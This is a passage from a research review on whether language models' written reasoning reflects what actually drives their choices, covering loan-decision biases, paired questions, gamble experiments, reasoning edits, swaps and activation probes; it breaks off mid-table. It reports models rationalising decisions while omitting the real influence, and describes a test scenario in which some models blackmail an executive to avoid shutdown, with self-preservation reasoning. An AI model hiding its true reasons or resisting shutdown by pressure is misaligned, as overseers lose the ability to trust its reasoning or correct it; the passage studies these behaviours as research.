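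The researchers had a language model read a few files and propose attributes that might sway a decision. It then wrote two versions of each file, one with the attribute and one without. The researchers counted how often the decision flipped in each direction, corrected for the number of attributes tested, and discarded any attribute that the model making the decision cited as a reason in more than 30% of flipped decisions. The remaining attributes shifted approval rates by between 1.5 and 6 percentage points. Both Gemma 3 models, for example, favoured loan applications written in a formal tone.

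Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair of files that differed only in a sentence about religion, the model called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in one response and said in the other that good credit outweighed it. It did not cite religion as a factor in either response. This is close to a textbook rationalisation, because the model weighed the same ratio differently to justify opposite decisions.

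Across all the loan files, Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in 12.4% of the decisions that flipped. Each version of a file received only one response, so some decisions would have flipped by chance. The published significance level implies roughly 350 flips among 2,500 files, and a shift of 3.7 points is a net difference of about 93. Religion may therefore have decided only about a quarter of the flips. If so, a model that always disclosed religion's influence would have cited it in about a quarter of them, twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4 did.

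Arcuschin and colleagues point out that some omitted influences may also be legitimate. A rewritten file may differ in more than the intended attribute, and their method can miss an influence that no model proposes. Models also differ in how often they mention an influence. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Training a model to reason made little difference in the one comparison the researchers ran. QwQ-32B and a related model without that training had the same number of unstated biases in loan decisions.

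*Would this change your answer?* (2026), which also goes beyond planted hints, distinguishes two ways a model's reasons can fail. The model may name the wrong cause, as when one picked the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* and attributed the choice to the show's success. It may also say nothing false but leave out so much that nobody could predict its action from its reasoning.

### Two questions with opposite answers

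Researchers can detect an unstated influence without planting a cue in the prompt by asking a comparison question both ways. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) built 4,834 pairs of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", using facts such as film release dates and river locations. Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes, so if a model answers no to both, at least one of its chains of thought supports a false conclusion.

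For example, when Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, it reasoned about hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In one of those 126 runs, it gave a different reason, that places on different continents cannot meaningfully be south of each other.

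Models also make mistakes at random, and the researchers had to keep these apart from bias. They drew ten responses to each question and counted a pair only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, so at least 15 of its 20 answers were the same word.
- Across all questions of that type, such as which of two books is shorter, the model leaned towards yes or no by at least 5% from an even split.
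- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

The first condition excludes a model that has a fact wrong, because it would answer both questions wrongly and its accuracy would not differ between them. It doesn't exclude guessing, since a model that tossed a coin for every answer would meet it on about 4% of pairs. The second condition excludes most guessing, because a full group of 100 pairs produces 2,000 answers and coin tosses would almost never lean 5 points to one side. The researchers also checked the eight models with the lowest rates by drawing 100 responses per question, and on average 76% of the flagged pairs still qualified. The rest were presumably borderline cases or flukes.

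| Model | Share of pairs flagged |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04% |

The last figure represents two pairs. It is so low partly because this version, which had a small allowance for reasoning, declined to answer at least once in ten tries on 27% of the questions. With a much larger allowance, it declined less often and invented more, and its rate rose slightly.

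In a flagged pair, the wording of the question swayed the answer, but the model did not necessarily settle on "no" and then look for arguments. The wording might have changed which facts the model recalled, and the model might then have reasoned honestly from them. In about half of the flagged pairs (the median across models), the only fault was a fact that changed between the two responses, which is consistent with either explanation. In a median of 18% of flagged pairs, the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed, which faulty recall cannot explain. Arcuschin and colleagues also found traces of the bias inside a model before it began to reason, though they call their evidence for rationalisation preliminary.

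They add that such errors would be harder to detect in matters of judgement, which include gambles near the switching point.

### Choosing a gamble and putting a price on it

A model's preference between gambles can also be tested by asking about it in two ways. For example, an 80% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $40 both have an expected value of $8. An experimenter can ask which one the model prefers, or ask separately for the lowest price at which it would sell each. The two methods should produce the same ranking, but psychologists found in the early 1970s that people often choose the gamble with the likelier prize and set a higher price on the one with the larger prize.

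A preregistered experiment in 2026 found the same reversal in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of gambles of this kind and 8 control pairs in which one gamble was plainly better. For each pair, each model answered one choice question and two pricing questions. It answered every question ten times in each of three formats, at both its lowest and highest reasoning settings. The 25,920 calls were separate, so no model had its earlier answers in context.

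The experimenter measured how often a randomly drawn choice and a randomly drawn pair of prices would disagree:

inconsistency = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

Here p is the share of runs in which the model chooses the gamble with the more likely prize, and q is the probability that it prices that gamble higher. If a model chooses that gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time, the inconsistency rate is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 59%. In the main format, inconsistency averaged 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest.

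Random answers alone can produce a high rate, since an indifferent model that answered both kinds of question by coin toss would score 50%. The gap between p and q is better evidence of a real reversal, because it is the lowest rate of disagreement possible however the answers are paired. It averaged 34.2% at the lowest settings and 27.1% at the highest. Most of the disagreement was also in the direction usually seen in people. Models were rarely inconsistent on the control pairs, so they could evidently compare gambles when the comparison was easy. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) attributes the human reversal to the same difficulty of comparing options that trade risk against payoff.

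The experimenter calls the work unfinished and says it cannot separate several possible explanations. The models may focus on the odds when asked to choose and on the payoff when asked for a price, or they may have learned the pattern from textbook examples. The highest reasoning settings also produced about ten times as much visible text on average, and each provider's settings may change other things besides the amount of reasoning.

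The larger gap is that the experiment did not examine any reasons. The reversal shows that the form of the question affects the ranking, but a model's explanations of its choice and its price could both be true. For example, it could say that it chose the first gamble for its better odds and priced the second by starting from the $40. The model would be wrong only if it claimed a general preference, such as valuing certainty over the size of the prize, that should also have governed its prices.

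Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, used pictures as the irrelevant influence. Eight GPT models chose repeatedly between a bond that paid $3 and a stock that either gained or lost $10. A good stock gained 75% of the time, and a bad one 25%. The stock's expected value was $5 if it was good and −$5 if it was bad, so a risk-neutral investor should buy it only when at least 80% sure that it was good (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3). Before each choice, the model looked at a picture and wrote down the memories the picture evoked. Zheng told the models that the pictures had nothing to do with the investment.

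Zheng found that cheerful pictures raised the share of stock purchases by 16.8 percentage points over gloomy ones, while the models' stated probabilities that the stock was good barely changed. The models answered only "stock" or "bond", so they gave no reasons that Zheng could check. But anyone who took the stated probability as the reason for the choice would have missed the picture's effect. Once Zheng controlled for the mood of the memories the model had written, the picture had no significant effect, which suggests that it influenced the choice through those memories. Timing may partly explain the gap between belief and choice, because the stated probabilities also shifted when the probability question came straight after the picture. Models in the GPT-5 series were less susceptible.

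An influence can come from a model's training instead of the prompt. Zheng also trained copies of GPT-4o-mini on invented restaurant reviews. Those trained on favourable reviews bought the stock 51% of the time, compared with 42% for those trained on unfavourable ones. A model would need to know something about its own training to report this influence.

### Emotional labels at a slot machine

In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) compares GPT-4.1's choices with its stated feelings. The model played a simulated slot machine in the role of a rich, middle-income or poor person. In each round it decided whether to play or stop, set a bet, and filled in a form with several scores, an emotion, a strategy label and a summary of its reasoning. The poor persona played for 37.4 rounds on average and the rich one for 1.1. The prompts encouraged this difference,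 with instructions for the rich persona to avoid unnecessary risk and for the poor one to take calculated risks.

Dubedy concludes that the emotional labels are post hoc annotations that did not drive the decisions. The main evidence is a strong statistical association between emotion and strategy labels, and 302 rounds in which the poor persona described itself as both cautious and risk-seeking at an unfavourable machine. Dubedy argues that this combination should have been nearly absent if caution had caused prudent play.

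As Dubedy acknowledges, the association cannot show whether the labels drive decisions or merely describe them, because either could produce it. It also relates two labels to each other and leaves out the decision to play or stop. Much of it probably comes from the personas. The rich and middle-income personas were mostly labelled cautious and risk-averse, and the poor persona was mostly labelled curious and risk-seeking, so pooling them links the two labels even if neither affects the other. The test also treats 6,950 rounds as independent, although they come from only 450 sessions.

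The count of 302 is hard to interpret without a base rate. The poor persona chose the risk-seeking label in about 85% of its rounds, so many of its cautious rounds would have that label even if caution had no effect. The relevant comparison is how often cautious rounds and other rounds had the label. Dubedy also reports that 61% of cautious rounds were risk-seeking. That figure cannot cover all three personas together, because the paper's other figures imply that the poor persona accounts for only about 43% of cautious rounds and that the other two were almost never risk-seeking. If the 61% describes the poor persona alone, about 89% of its other rounds were risk-seeking. Caution would then have been associated with less risk-seeking, as expected if the label were meaningful.

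The poor persona bet less when it rated the risk higher (a correlation of −0.41). Dubedy counts this as a second mismatch, but betting less when the risk seems greater is a normal protective response, and the paper itself lists it as one of two consistent patterns.

The conclusion may still be right, but for a reason unrelated to these statistics. Dubedy lists the decision as the first field of the form and the emotion several fields later. If the model filled in the fields in that order, it decided before it named the emotion, so the design guaranteed that the label could not affect that round's decision. To test whether a stated emotion can influence a bet, an experimenter would have to ask for the emotion first and then change it.

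### Reasons that vary with the situation

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, draw the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. They entered models in tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns 0. Chance decides when a match ends, and the prompt stated the odds, so the game involves risk even though the players aren't choosing between lotteries. The models wrote their reasons before each move, almost 32,000 times.

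Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that writing the rationale is how the model reaches its decision. They observe that models cooperated less when their rationales discussed the opponent's likely strategy, and that Google's Gemini discussed it less often after the opponent defected (70.2% of the time) than after the opponent cooperated (78.5%). They say there would be no reason for the rationales to vary so systematically if they were only justifications produced after the fact.

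But it would, because a plausible justification has to fit the situation, and the situation also affects the choice. Take a 50% chance of $100 and suppose that the sure alternative is $20 in half of the prompts and $45 in the other half. At $20 a model gambles 90% of the time and mentions expected value in 90% of its explanations. At $45 both figures are 10%. Suppose also that, at either amount, mentioning expected value makes no difference to the choice. With 100 runs at each amount, the results are as follows (all invented):

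| | Runs | Gambles | Rate of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions expected value | 100 | 82 | 82% |
| Does not mention it | 100 | 18 | 18% |

The sure amount causes both the model's choice and its explanation, so the explanation predicts the choice very well without affecting it. In an extreme case from slot-machine experiments, a prompt tells the model to set itself a target, and the model then writes about targets. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) rightly calls measuring these mentions of targets close to tautological.

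In the tournaments, the record of earlier moves and the chance that the match will end affect both a model's choice and its rationale. An opponent who keeps defecting gives a model a reason to defect and something to write about. When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, Gemini mentioned the time horizon in 146 of 148 sampled rationales and cooperated in only one of them. Every one of those prompts included the 75% figure. The finding that Gemini discussed opponents less after a defection is even weaker evidence, because it relates the rationale to the situation, not to the model's choice.

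That single act of cooperation is better evidence for Payne and Alloui-Cros's view. Gemini had written that the match should last four rounds on average, when the correct figure is 1.33, and argued that cooperation would be worthwhile over that many rounds. Only Gemini's text contained the error, so the odds in the prompt cannot directly explain why the move fitted it. But the models in the paired-question study also misstated facts in ways that suited their answers, so Gemini may have already been inclined to cooperate and made a mistake that supported doing so. One case is not enough to tell whether the mistake caused the choice.

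Payne and Alloui-Cros pooled rationales from matches with different opponents and histories, so their correlations cannot separate the effect of the words from that of the situation. Repeated runs on one identical prompt would give a better comparison, because the model starts from the same computation each time and its runs diverge only through the tokens it samples. If it gambles more often after writing about expected value than after writing about caution, the difference must come from something in the text, though possibly from a sentence earlier than the argument itself.

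## Changing the written reasoning and watching the choice

A researcher could test whether Gemini's mistake about the length of the match caused it to cooperate by correcting the mistaken sentence, letting the model continue from there, and repeating this many times. Experiments like this measure text dependence. Most have used exam questions or ethical dilemmas, and only a few have used gambles.

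### Asking for reasons or forbidding them

The simplest change is to vary whether the model gives any reasons. Ge and colleagues had 20 models choose between gambles and answer with a letter alone, a letter "plus one brief sentence for explanation", or a letter plus a brief mathematical explanation. They used three pairs of gambles, which they also gave to 360 people in the United States. One pair was a sure $3,500 against an 80% chance of $5,000, which averages $4,000. In another pair, the averages were only 36 cents apart. They presented each pair as gains and as losses, in both orders, and either with stated odds or as a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Each model answered each of 324 questions ten times.

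The researchers then correlated each model's choices with those of an imaginary chooser who always takes the option with the higher expected value. The correlation was between 0.86 and 1 for the leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and below 0.5 for the leading conversational ones. For people it was only 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. No leading model chose much like people. The closest was Claude Haiku 4.5, whose choices had a correlation of 0.42 with people's. The order of the options and whether the prompt described gains or losses also swayed conversational models more than people. When the odds had to be worked out from past payoffs, the conversational models' choices moved much further from expected value than those of the leading reasoning models.

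In most conversational models, asking for a short explanation moved choices towards expected value, and asking for a mathematical one moved them part of the way back. But both requests moved Claude Haiku 4.5's choices further from expected value. Four of the seven reasoning models hardly changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the conversational pattern, while Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo3-32B-Think changed only when the prompt asked for mathematics. Ge and colleagues suggest that a model without training in mathematical reasoning may respond to a request for mathematics by writing more without calculating any better. Their comparisons of related models support the importance of that training, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model and its mathematical variant like a reasoning model.

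The wording of the prompts limits what we can learn about reasons from these results. The prompts mention the choice before the explanation, and a conversational model that kept to this order would give its explanation too late to affect its choice. Any shift would then have to come from the request for an explanation. Reasoning models may have written a chain of thought first even when told to reply with only a letter, so their choices could have been stable because they were reasoning in all three conditions. The study also offers no human comparison for the effect of explaining, because its human participants did not answer under all three conditions.

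Buchanan and Foster told four models to explain their thinking before choosing a portfolio. Choices became more deterministic, but the effect on risk aversion was mixed. The bias towards options in a particular position grew in most of the models. The estimate of this bias, where zero means no bias, rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.72 to 2.13 in Gemma 2 9B. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the reasoning may rationalise the position bias instead of correcting it.

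Many newer models have a setting that turns reasoning on or off. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) compared four models' decisions to comply with or refuse requests, and found the same decision with reasoning on and off for 70% to 97% of prompts. Many requests are clear enough to need no reasoning, so this agreement doesn't show that reasoning is useless. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) points out that Gemini 3 Flash still does a little reasoning at its lowest setting, so "off" does not always mean that a model has stopped reasoning.

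Varying the amount of reasoning is also a poor way to learn how particular reasons affect a model's choice, so researchers have to change the text itself. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), inserting reasoning that prioritised protection made models more likely to choose the protective action, but raising their thinking effort did not reliably do so.

### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the text

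Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced the tests that most later work adapts. They had a large conversational model answer eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought per question, averaging four sentences each. They then altered the chains in four ways.

In the first test, the researchers cut each chain of reasoning short after every sentence, asked for an answer, and counted how often it matched the answer after the full text. Suppose a model writes four sentences about the $40 offer. If it has to choose after zero, one, two or three sentences, it makes its final choice 60%, 65%, 80% and 95% of the time (invented figures), and after all four it always does. The shortfalls from 100% are 40, 35, 20, 5 and 0 points. The area under these shortfalls, plotted against the share of the text written,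 is 0.20. An area of zero would mean that cutting the text never changed the choice.

In the second test, another model rewrites one sentence of the reasoning so that it contains a mistake, and the original model continues from there. One problem stated that 30% of a population owned a television and that 24% of those owners had at least four. The altered sentence changed the 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. It followed the altered sentence even though the correct figure was still in the question.

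| Type of question | Area when text is cut | Area when a mistake is inserted | Change in accuracy from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 |
| Logic problems (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| Mixed exam questions (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | +3.8 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 |

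Dependence on the text thus varied greatly with the task and had little to do with whether the text helped. Reasoning barely improved accuracy on the logic problems, yet it changed many answers. This matters for gambles near the switching point, where neither choice is an error, so accuracy cannot show whether the reasoning had an effect.

Lanham and colleagues paraphrased the written reasoning to test whether its exact wording carries information that human readers cannot see. A second model, which had not seen the question, reworded the opening of the reasoning, and the original model finished it. They did not paraphrase the ending because the last sentences usually state the answer. Accuracy stayed almost the same, so a hidden code in the wording is unlikely to explain the benefit of reasoning.

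The filler test replaces the whole chain with dots to check whether a model benefits merely from the extra computation of producing more tokens. Accuracy did not rise on any of the eight sets, and it fell slightly on some, possibly because long strings of dots are unlike the text in the model's training data. Zaman and Srivastava therefore replace the chain with a single "...", which gives more reliable measurements.

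Lanham and colleagues suspected that a model depends on its written reasoning mainly when it cannot answer without it. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) more often than those of a model with 175 billion. Models also depended less on their reasoning as addition problems became easier.

Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, tested the same idea by changing the language. They gave four small models the same exam questions in eight languages and replaced one word of the reasoning with its opposite. On knowledge questions, this shifted the model's confidence in 4% of English answers and 35% of answers in Yoruba, a language with far less text to learn from. Among questions with usable answers in both languages, the altered word changed only the Yoruba answer 80 times and only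 the English answer 9 times. On questions that required calculation or logic, the counts were 73 and 40, a much smaller gap. Only 35% of the Yoruba responses were usable, compared with 97% of the English ones, so the Yoruba results come from a selected group. Still, the pattern fits the idea that models rely on their written reasoning when they cannot recall the answer.

If this extends to gambles, a capable model may be able to compare $40 with a coin flip for $100 without writing anything, because the comparison takes one multiplication. It would be more likely to depend on its written reasoning when a gamble has six possible payoffs. An experimenter could test this by adding outcomes while keeping the expected value and the spread of payoffs roughly constant.

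Tests with the same name can differ in practice. Lanham and colleagues used paraphrasing as a harmless control. Resck and colleagues later found that their paraphrases changed the answer twice as often as their inserted mistakes did, so they classed paraphrasing as a form of corruption.

### Edits that the model corrects or obeys

When a mistake inserted into a model's written reasoning does not change its choice, the choice may not have depended on the reasoning. The model may also have corrected the mistake, in which case it was using the text closely. Counting only the changed answers does not distinguish these two cases.

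von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, show how common correction is. They made seven kinds of edit to the reasoning of nine models, at five points in each text, on mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine could solve. The edits included false facts, wrong steps, random characters and passages from Wikipedia. The models nearly always recovered. After a false claim about multiplying by nine, for example, one wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem. Expressions of doubt became more frequent straight after an edit and returned to normal within about five sentences.

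Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit, although it was supposed to preserve the meaning. The paraphrases removed many expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the more confident style, expressing doubt in about 8% of sentences instead of the usual 15% or so. An edit to style can therefore change how a model goes on to reason, and a researcher could wrongly attribute the result to the content.

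An edit can also exaggerate the influence of reasons. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* used requests for lists that nearly always include a particular item, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The researchers inserted a sentence into the chain of thought stating a decision to leave the item out and a reason for it. The item's rate of appearance fell from over 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the reason given. This is strong evidence that text can control an answer, but the effect may have come from the decision rather than the reason. The equivalent for a gamble would be "I should avoid the gamble because it is risky", and a model that then took the $40 might have followed the decision without using the reason.

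### Resampling instead of editing

Macar and colleagues avoid inserting text the model didn't write by having it generate the replacements itself. They keep the reasoning up to a chosen sentence, have the model continue from there many times, and compare the outcomes of continuations that express a given idea with the outcomes of those that don't. All the continuations share the same question and earlier reasoning, so neither can explain a difference in outcomes.

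In one experiment, researchers edited models' written reasoning in a scenario where an AI agent that handles company email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing him. The researchers tried to discourage this by adding sentences to the reasoning, such as expressions of doubt, ethical concerns or alternative options. Handwritten sentences had effects close to zero on average, as did sentences taken from other models or from the same model in another context. Sentences that the model itself produced at that point in the reasoning had much larger effects, and some kinds reduced the rate of blackmail by as much as 100%. Handwritten sentences often did not fit the surrounding text, and the model ignored or soon overrode them.

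So a weak effect from a handwritten edit is poor evidence that reasons of that kind do not matter. Resampling has larger effects, but a sentence that the model writes to express doubt may also introduce a new plan, which could cause part of the effect.

Resampling also deals with a problem that simple deletion cannot solve, which is that a model often repeats a deleted idea a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues resample until the idea stays out of the text, and they count the attempts this takes. They then compare outcomes with and without the idea:

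importance = Σ p′(a) ln[p′(a)/p(a)]

Here p(a) is the probability of outcome a when the sentence is present, p′(a) is its probability when the idea never appears, and the sum runs over all outcomes. If a model gambles 70% of the time when a sentence about expected value is present and 50% of the time when the idea never appears, the importance is about 0.087. An importance of zero means the idea made no difference.

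Sentences about self-preservation, such as one saying that the agent's survival comes first, scored only about 0.001 to 0.003 in the blackmail scenario. For two equally likely options, a score of 0.002 would correspond to a shift of about 3 percentage points. These sentences were also the easiest to remove, taking one to four attempts. Sentences that set out a plan mattered more. Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival look more like post hoc rationalisation than causes of the blackmail, but they do not regard the finding as definitive. One reason for caution is that the method keeps only runs in which the removed idea never returns. Those runs may differ in other ways, since an idea is less likely to return when the reasoning has already taken another direction.

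In the same study, researchers took 40 chains of thought in which a model had adopted a hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and pasted growing portions of each into a prompt with no hint. This kind of transplant would also show whether an order effect acts through the written reasoning. The model became more likely to give the hinted answer as the portion grew. The increase was usually gradual, with no jump at any one sentence, as one would expect if the hint nudged the reasoning slightly at many points. The hinted chains also contained the word "Wait" 30% less often, which suggests that the hint made the model less inclined to question itself.

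### Swapping reasoning about gambles

The most direct evidence on gambles comes from Zhu and colleagues, who exchanged whole chains of thought between two versions of a model. They started with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small conversational model, and trained it to predict human decisions about gambles, using a large dataset called choices13k. A typical problem offers a choice between $27 for sure and a gamble with a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. The model had to reason in writing and then predict what percentage of people chose each option. Zhu and colleagues used 13,102 problems for training and another 1,462 for testing.

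They trained the model by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a higher reward. The main reward was

R = 1 − |o − p|

where o is the predicted share of people choosing the second option and p is the actual share. If 71% of people chose it and the model predicted 60%, the reward was 1 − 0.11 = 0.89. Predictions that did not add up to 100% earned zero. A smaller bonus encouraged the model to give one properly formatted prediction and to place it after the reasoning.

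For each problem, the model wrote 12 responses, and the training compared each response's reward with the group's average. A response with a reward of 0.89 in a group averaging 0.80 had an advantage of 0.09, so the training made both its reasoning and its number more likely. The reward did not measure whether the reasons were true or sensible, so they could raise it only by leading to a better prediction.

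After training, Zhu and colleagues removed the formatted prediction from the end of each response, gave the remaining reasoning to the other version of the model, and asked it to finish. The table shows the mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and actual shares.

| Model making the prediction | With the base model's reasoning | With the trained model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
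| Base model | .0694 | .0212 |
| Trained model | .0695 | .0148 |

The square roots of these values give typical errors in percentage points. The base model was off by about 26 points with its own reasoning and 15 with the trained model's. The trained model was off by about 12 points with its own reasoning and 26 with the base model's.

When each model used its own text, the base model's error was .0694 and the trained model's was .0148, a gap of .0546. Giving the base model the trained model's text reduced its error to .0212, which closed 88% of the gap. Giving the trained model the base model's text raised its error to .0695, which closed the gap completely. The trained model predicted slightly better than the base model when both had good reasoning, but no better when both had poor reasoning. Its predictions evidently depended on the text. If it had worked out its prediction from the gamble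 alone and then written a justification, replacing the justification should have had little effect on its error.

A model can predict these choices just as well without writing any reasons. Zhu and colleagues trained two more copies of Qwen to give the percentages immediately, using two forms of supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce correct answers. These copies had errors of .0144 and .0155, statistically indistinguishable from the .0148 of the model that reasoned. Written reasoning therefore isn't needed to carry the information for a good prediction from the question to the answer.

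The researchers then asked these two copies to reason step by step and passed their reasoning to the base model. Its error was .0785 with one set of reasons and .0728 with the other, no better than the .0694 with its own. So a model can predict well and still, when asked, give reasons that don't contain what makes its predictions good, as one would expect of post hoc explanations. But the unfamiliar instruction to reason may also have worsened the copies' own predictions, so the comparison would be more decisive if it included their errors after they had written the reasons.

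Results from training a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, are consistent with this. The model predicted well after supervised training to answer immediately (an error of .0162) but badly after reinforcement learning to reason first (.0526). In its reasoning, it rarely calculated or compared expected values. Relying on reasoning without this important calculation may have made its predictions worse, although reinforcement learning could also have failed on such a small model for other reasons.

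The main weakness of the swap is that the reasoning may already have contained the answer. Zhu and colleagues removed only the formatted prediction at the end, and they list reaching a final prediction as one of five kinds of step in the trained model's reasoning. If a text ends by estimating that about 70% of people will gamble, the second model can just copy that figure. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) warns of the same problem in its own exchanges of reasoning between models.

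The errors fit the copying explanation rather well. A model that copied the base model's estimates would have the same error as the base model, and the trained model's error of .0695 is almost exactly the same. If the trained model had instead weighed the base model's arguments using what it had learned about human choices, it should have done at least a little better. Even if it copied the estimate, the earlier reasons could still matter, since they may have produced that estimate, but the swap cannot separate their effect from the number's. To separate them, an experimenter could cut each text off before its first estimate, or change a payoff in the reasoning and see whether the prediction changes accordingly.

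Swapping less of the text can give the opposite result. von Recum and colleagues had models continue from only about the first 30% of a chain of thought, after making one of their edits to it. A strong model, QwQ-32B, solved the problem more often than not in 97.1% of cases when it continued from a much weaker model's text, compared with 99.3% from its own. The weak model managed 67.1% from the strong model's text and 65.3% from its own. Most of the work remained at that point, whereas nearly all of it was already written in the gamble experiment, so the result depended on the ability of the model that finished the work.

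Even when reasoning strongly affects a prediction, it may poorly describe what the prediction is based on. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues replaced the human data with artificial choices that depended only on how many outcomes each option had. Two thirds of the imaginary choosers picked an option with one outcome over an option with two, whatever the payoffs and odds. The model learned to predict these choices almost perfectly, with a reward of about 0.97 out of 1. Yet complexity, here the number of outcomes, rose only from about 16th to about 6th place among the ideas in its reasoning, so several ideas irrelevant to the choices came up more often. This may be because the prompt still described the choices as human, as it did in the experiment with choices that maximised expected value.

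Readers also could not easily recognise the more useful reasoning. Twenty people, mostly graduate students and academics, compared explanations from the base model and the model trained on human choices, with the final predictions removed. They judged the trained model's explanation more reasonable 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing, even though that model's reasoning had cut the base model's error by about 70%.

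All these results concern predictions of what other people will choose. Such a prediction can be right or wrong, and the training rewarded reasoning that made it more accurate. When a model chooses for itself between $40 and a gamble, there is usually no correct answer, so its choice may depend much less on its written reasoning. To test this, an experimenter could train one copy of a model to be cautious and another to be bold, swap their written reasoning with the conclusions removed, and see whether each copy's choices change to match the reasoning it was given.

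## Reading the decision before the reasoning is written

Editing a model's reasoning can show whether its choice depends on that reasoning. Researchers can also look for the choice before the model has written anything. Once a model has read the offer of $40 or a coin flip, a probe on its activations may predict what it will choose. If it does, the reasoning that follows may only justify a choice the model has already made. But the probe may also succeed because the reasoning would predictably lead to that choice. Researchers have used such probes on decisions about software tools, general knowledge and conversation, none of which involved a gamble.

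### Training the probe and scoring it

A probe for the $40 decision takes the activations at the last token before the reasoning, a list x of a few thousand numbers, and gives each number a weight. In a common version, the probe's estimate of the probability that the model will gamble is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

where w·x is the sum of the activations multiplied by their weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b so that p comes close to 1 for runs that ended in the gamble and close to 0 for the others. The researchers then score the probe on questions they kept out of the training.

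The usual score is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen run that ended in the gamble has a higher p than a randomly chosen run that ended in the sure amount. Suppose p is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 in three gambling runs, and 0.7 and 0.2 in two cautious runs. The gambling run has the higher p in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Plain accuracy can mislead when one choice is rare. If a model gambles in only 13% of runs, a probe that always predicts caution is right 87% of the time, but its AUC is 0.5.

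A probe's high score means little without a baseline. Training a probe on shuffled labels shows how well it can do by chance. Reporting the best of many layers inflates the score unless the researchers pick the layer using only the training data. The most important baseline is a classifier given only the prompt text. If the sure amount varies from $5 to $80, a model will almost always gamble at $5 and almost never at $80, so the amount alone predicts the choice. The activations also contain the amount, so a probe could score well even if the model had not yet compared the options.

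What any probe can predict at this point is also limited, because repeated runs on one prompt diverge only once the model starts sampling tokens. If the model gambles in 60% of those runs, no probe can predict individual runs with more than 60% accuracy.

If the model always gambles on a prompt, its choice is perfectly predictable, but perhaps only because it works out the same expected value in writing every time. A choice is committed if different reasoning would no longer change it. A probe's score cannot distinguish a committed choice from a merely predictable one, so researchers have to intervene.

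### Deciding whether to call a tool

An AI agent that can call software functions, such as one that looks up the weather, has to decide for each request whether to use one. *Therefore I am. I Think* describes probes for this decision in two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Before the models had written any reasoning, the best probes scored above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. Scores fell about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by its end. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time.

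The researchers do not report how well a classifier could predict the decision from the prompt text alone. It might do well. For example, some When2Call requests come with no tools at all, and the researchers' BFCL set combines requests that no available tool fits with simple requests that a tool can handle. The early and late readings differ in up to a fifth of cases, which could be due to errors by the early probe or decisions that changed during the reasoning.

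To test whether the early signal affects behaviour, the researchers took a steering direction from the activations before the reasoning. They used it to try to cause calls on 100 new requests and prevent them on another 100. They report that steering changed between 7% and 79% of decisions overall. The table shows the results for the strongest steering.

| Model and benchmark | Reasoning | Calls prevented | Calls caused |
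|---|---|---|---|
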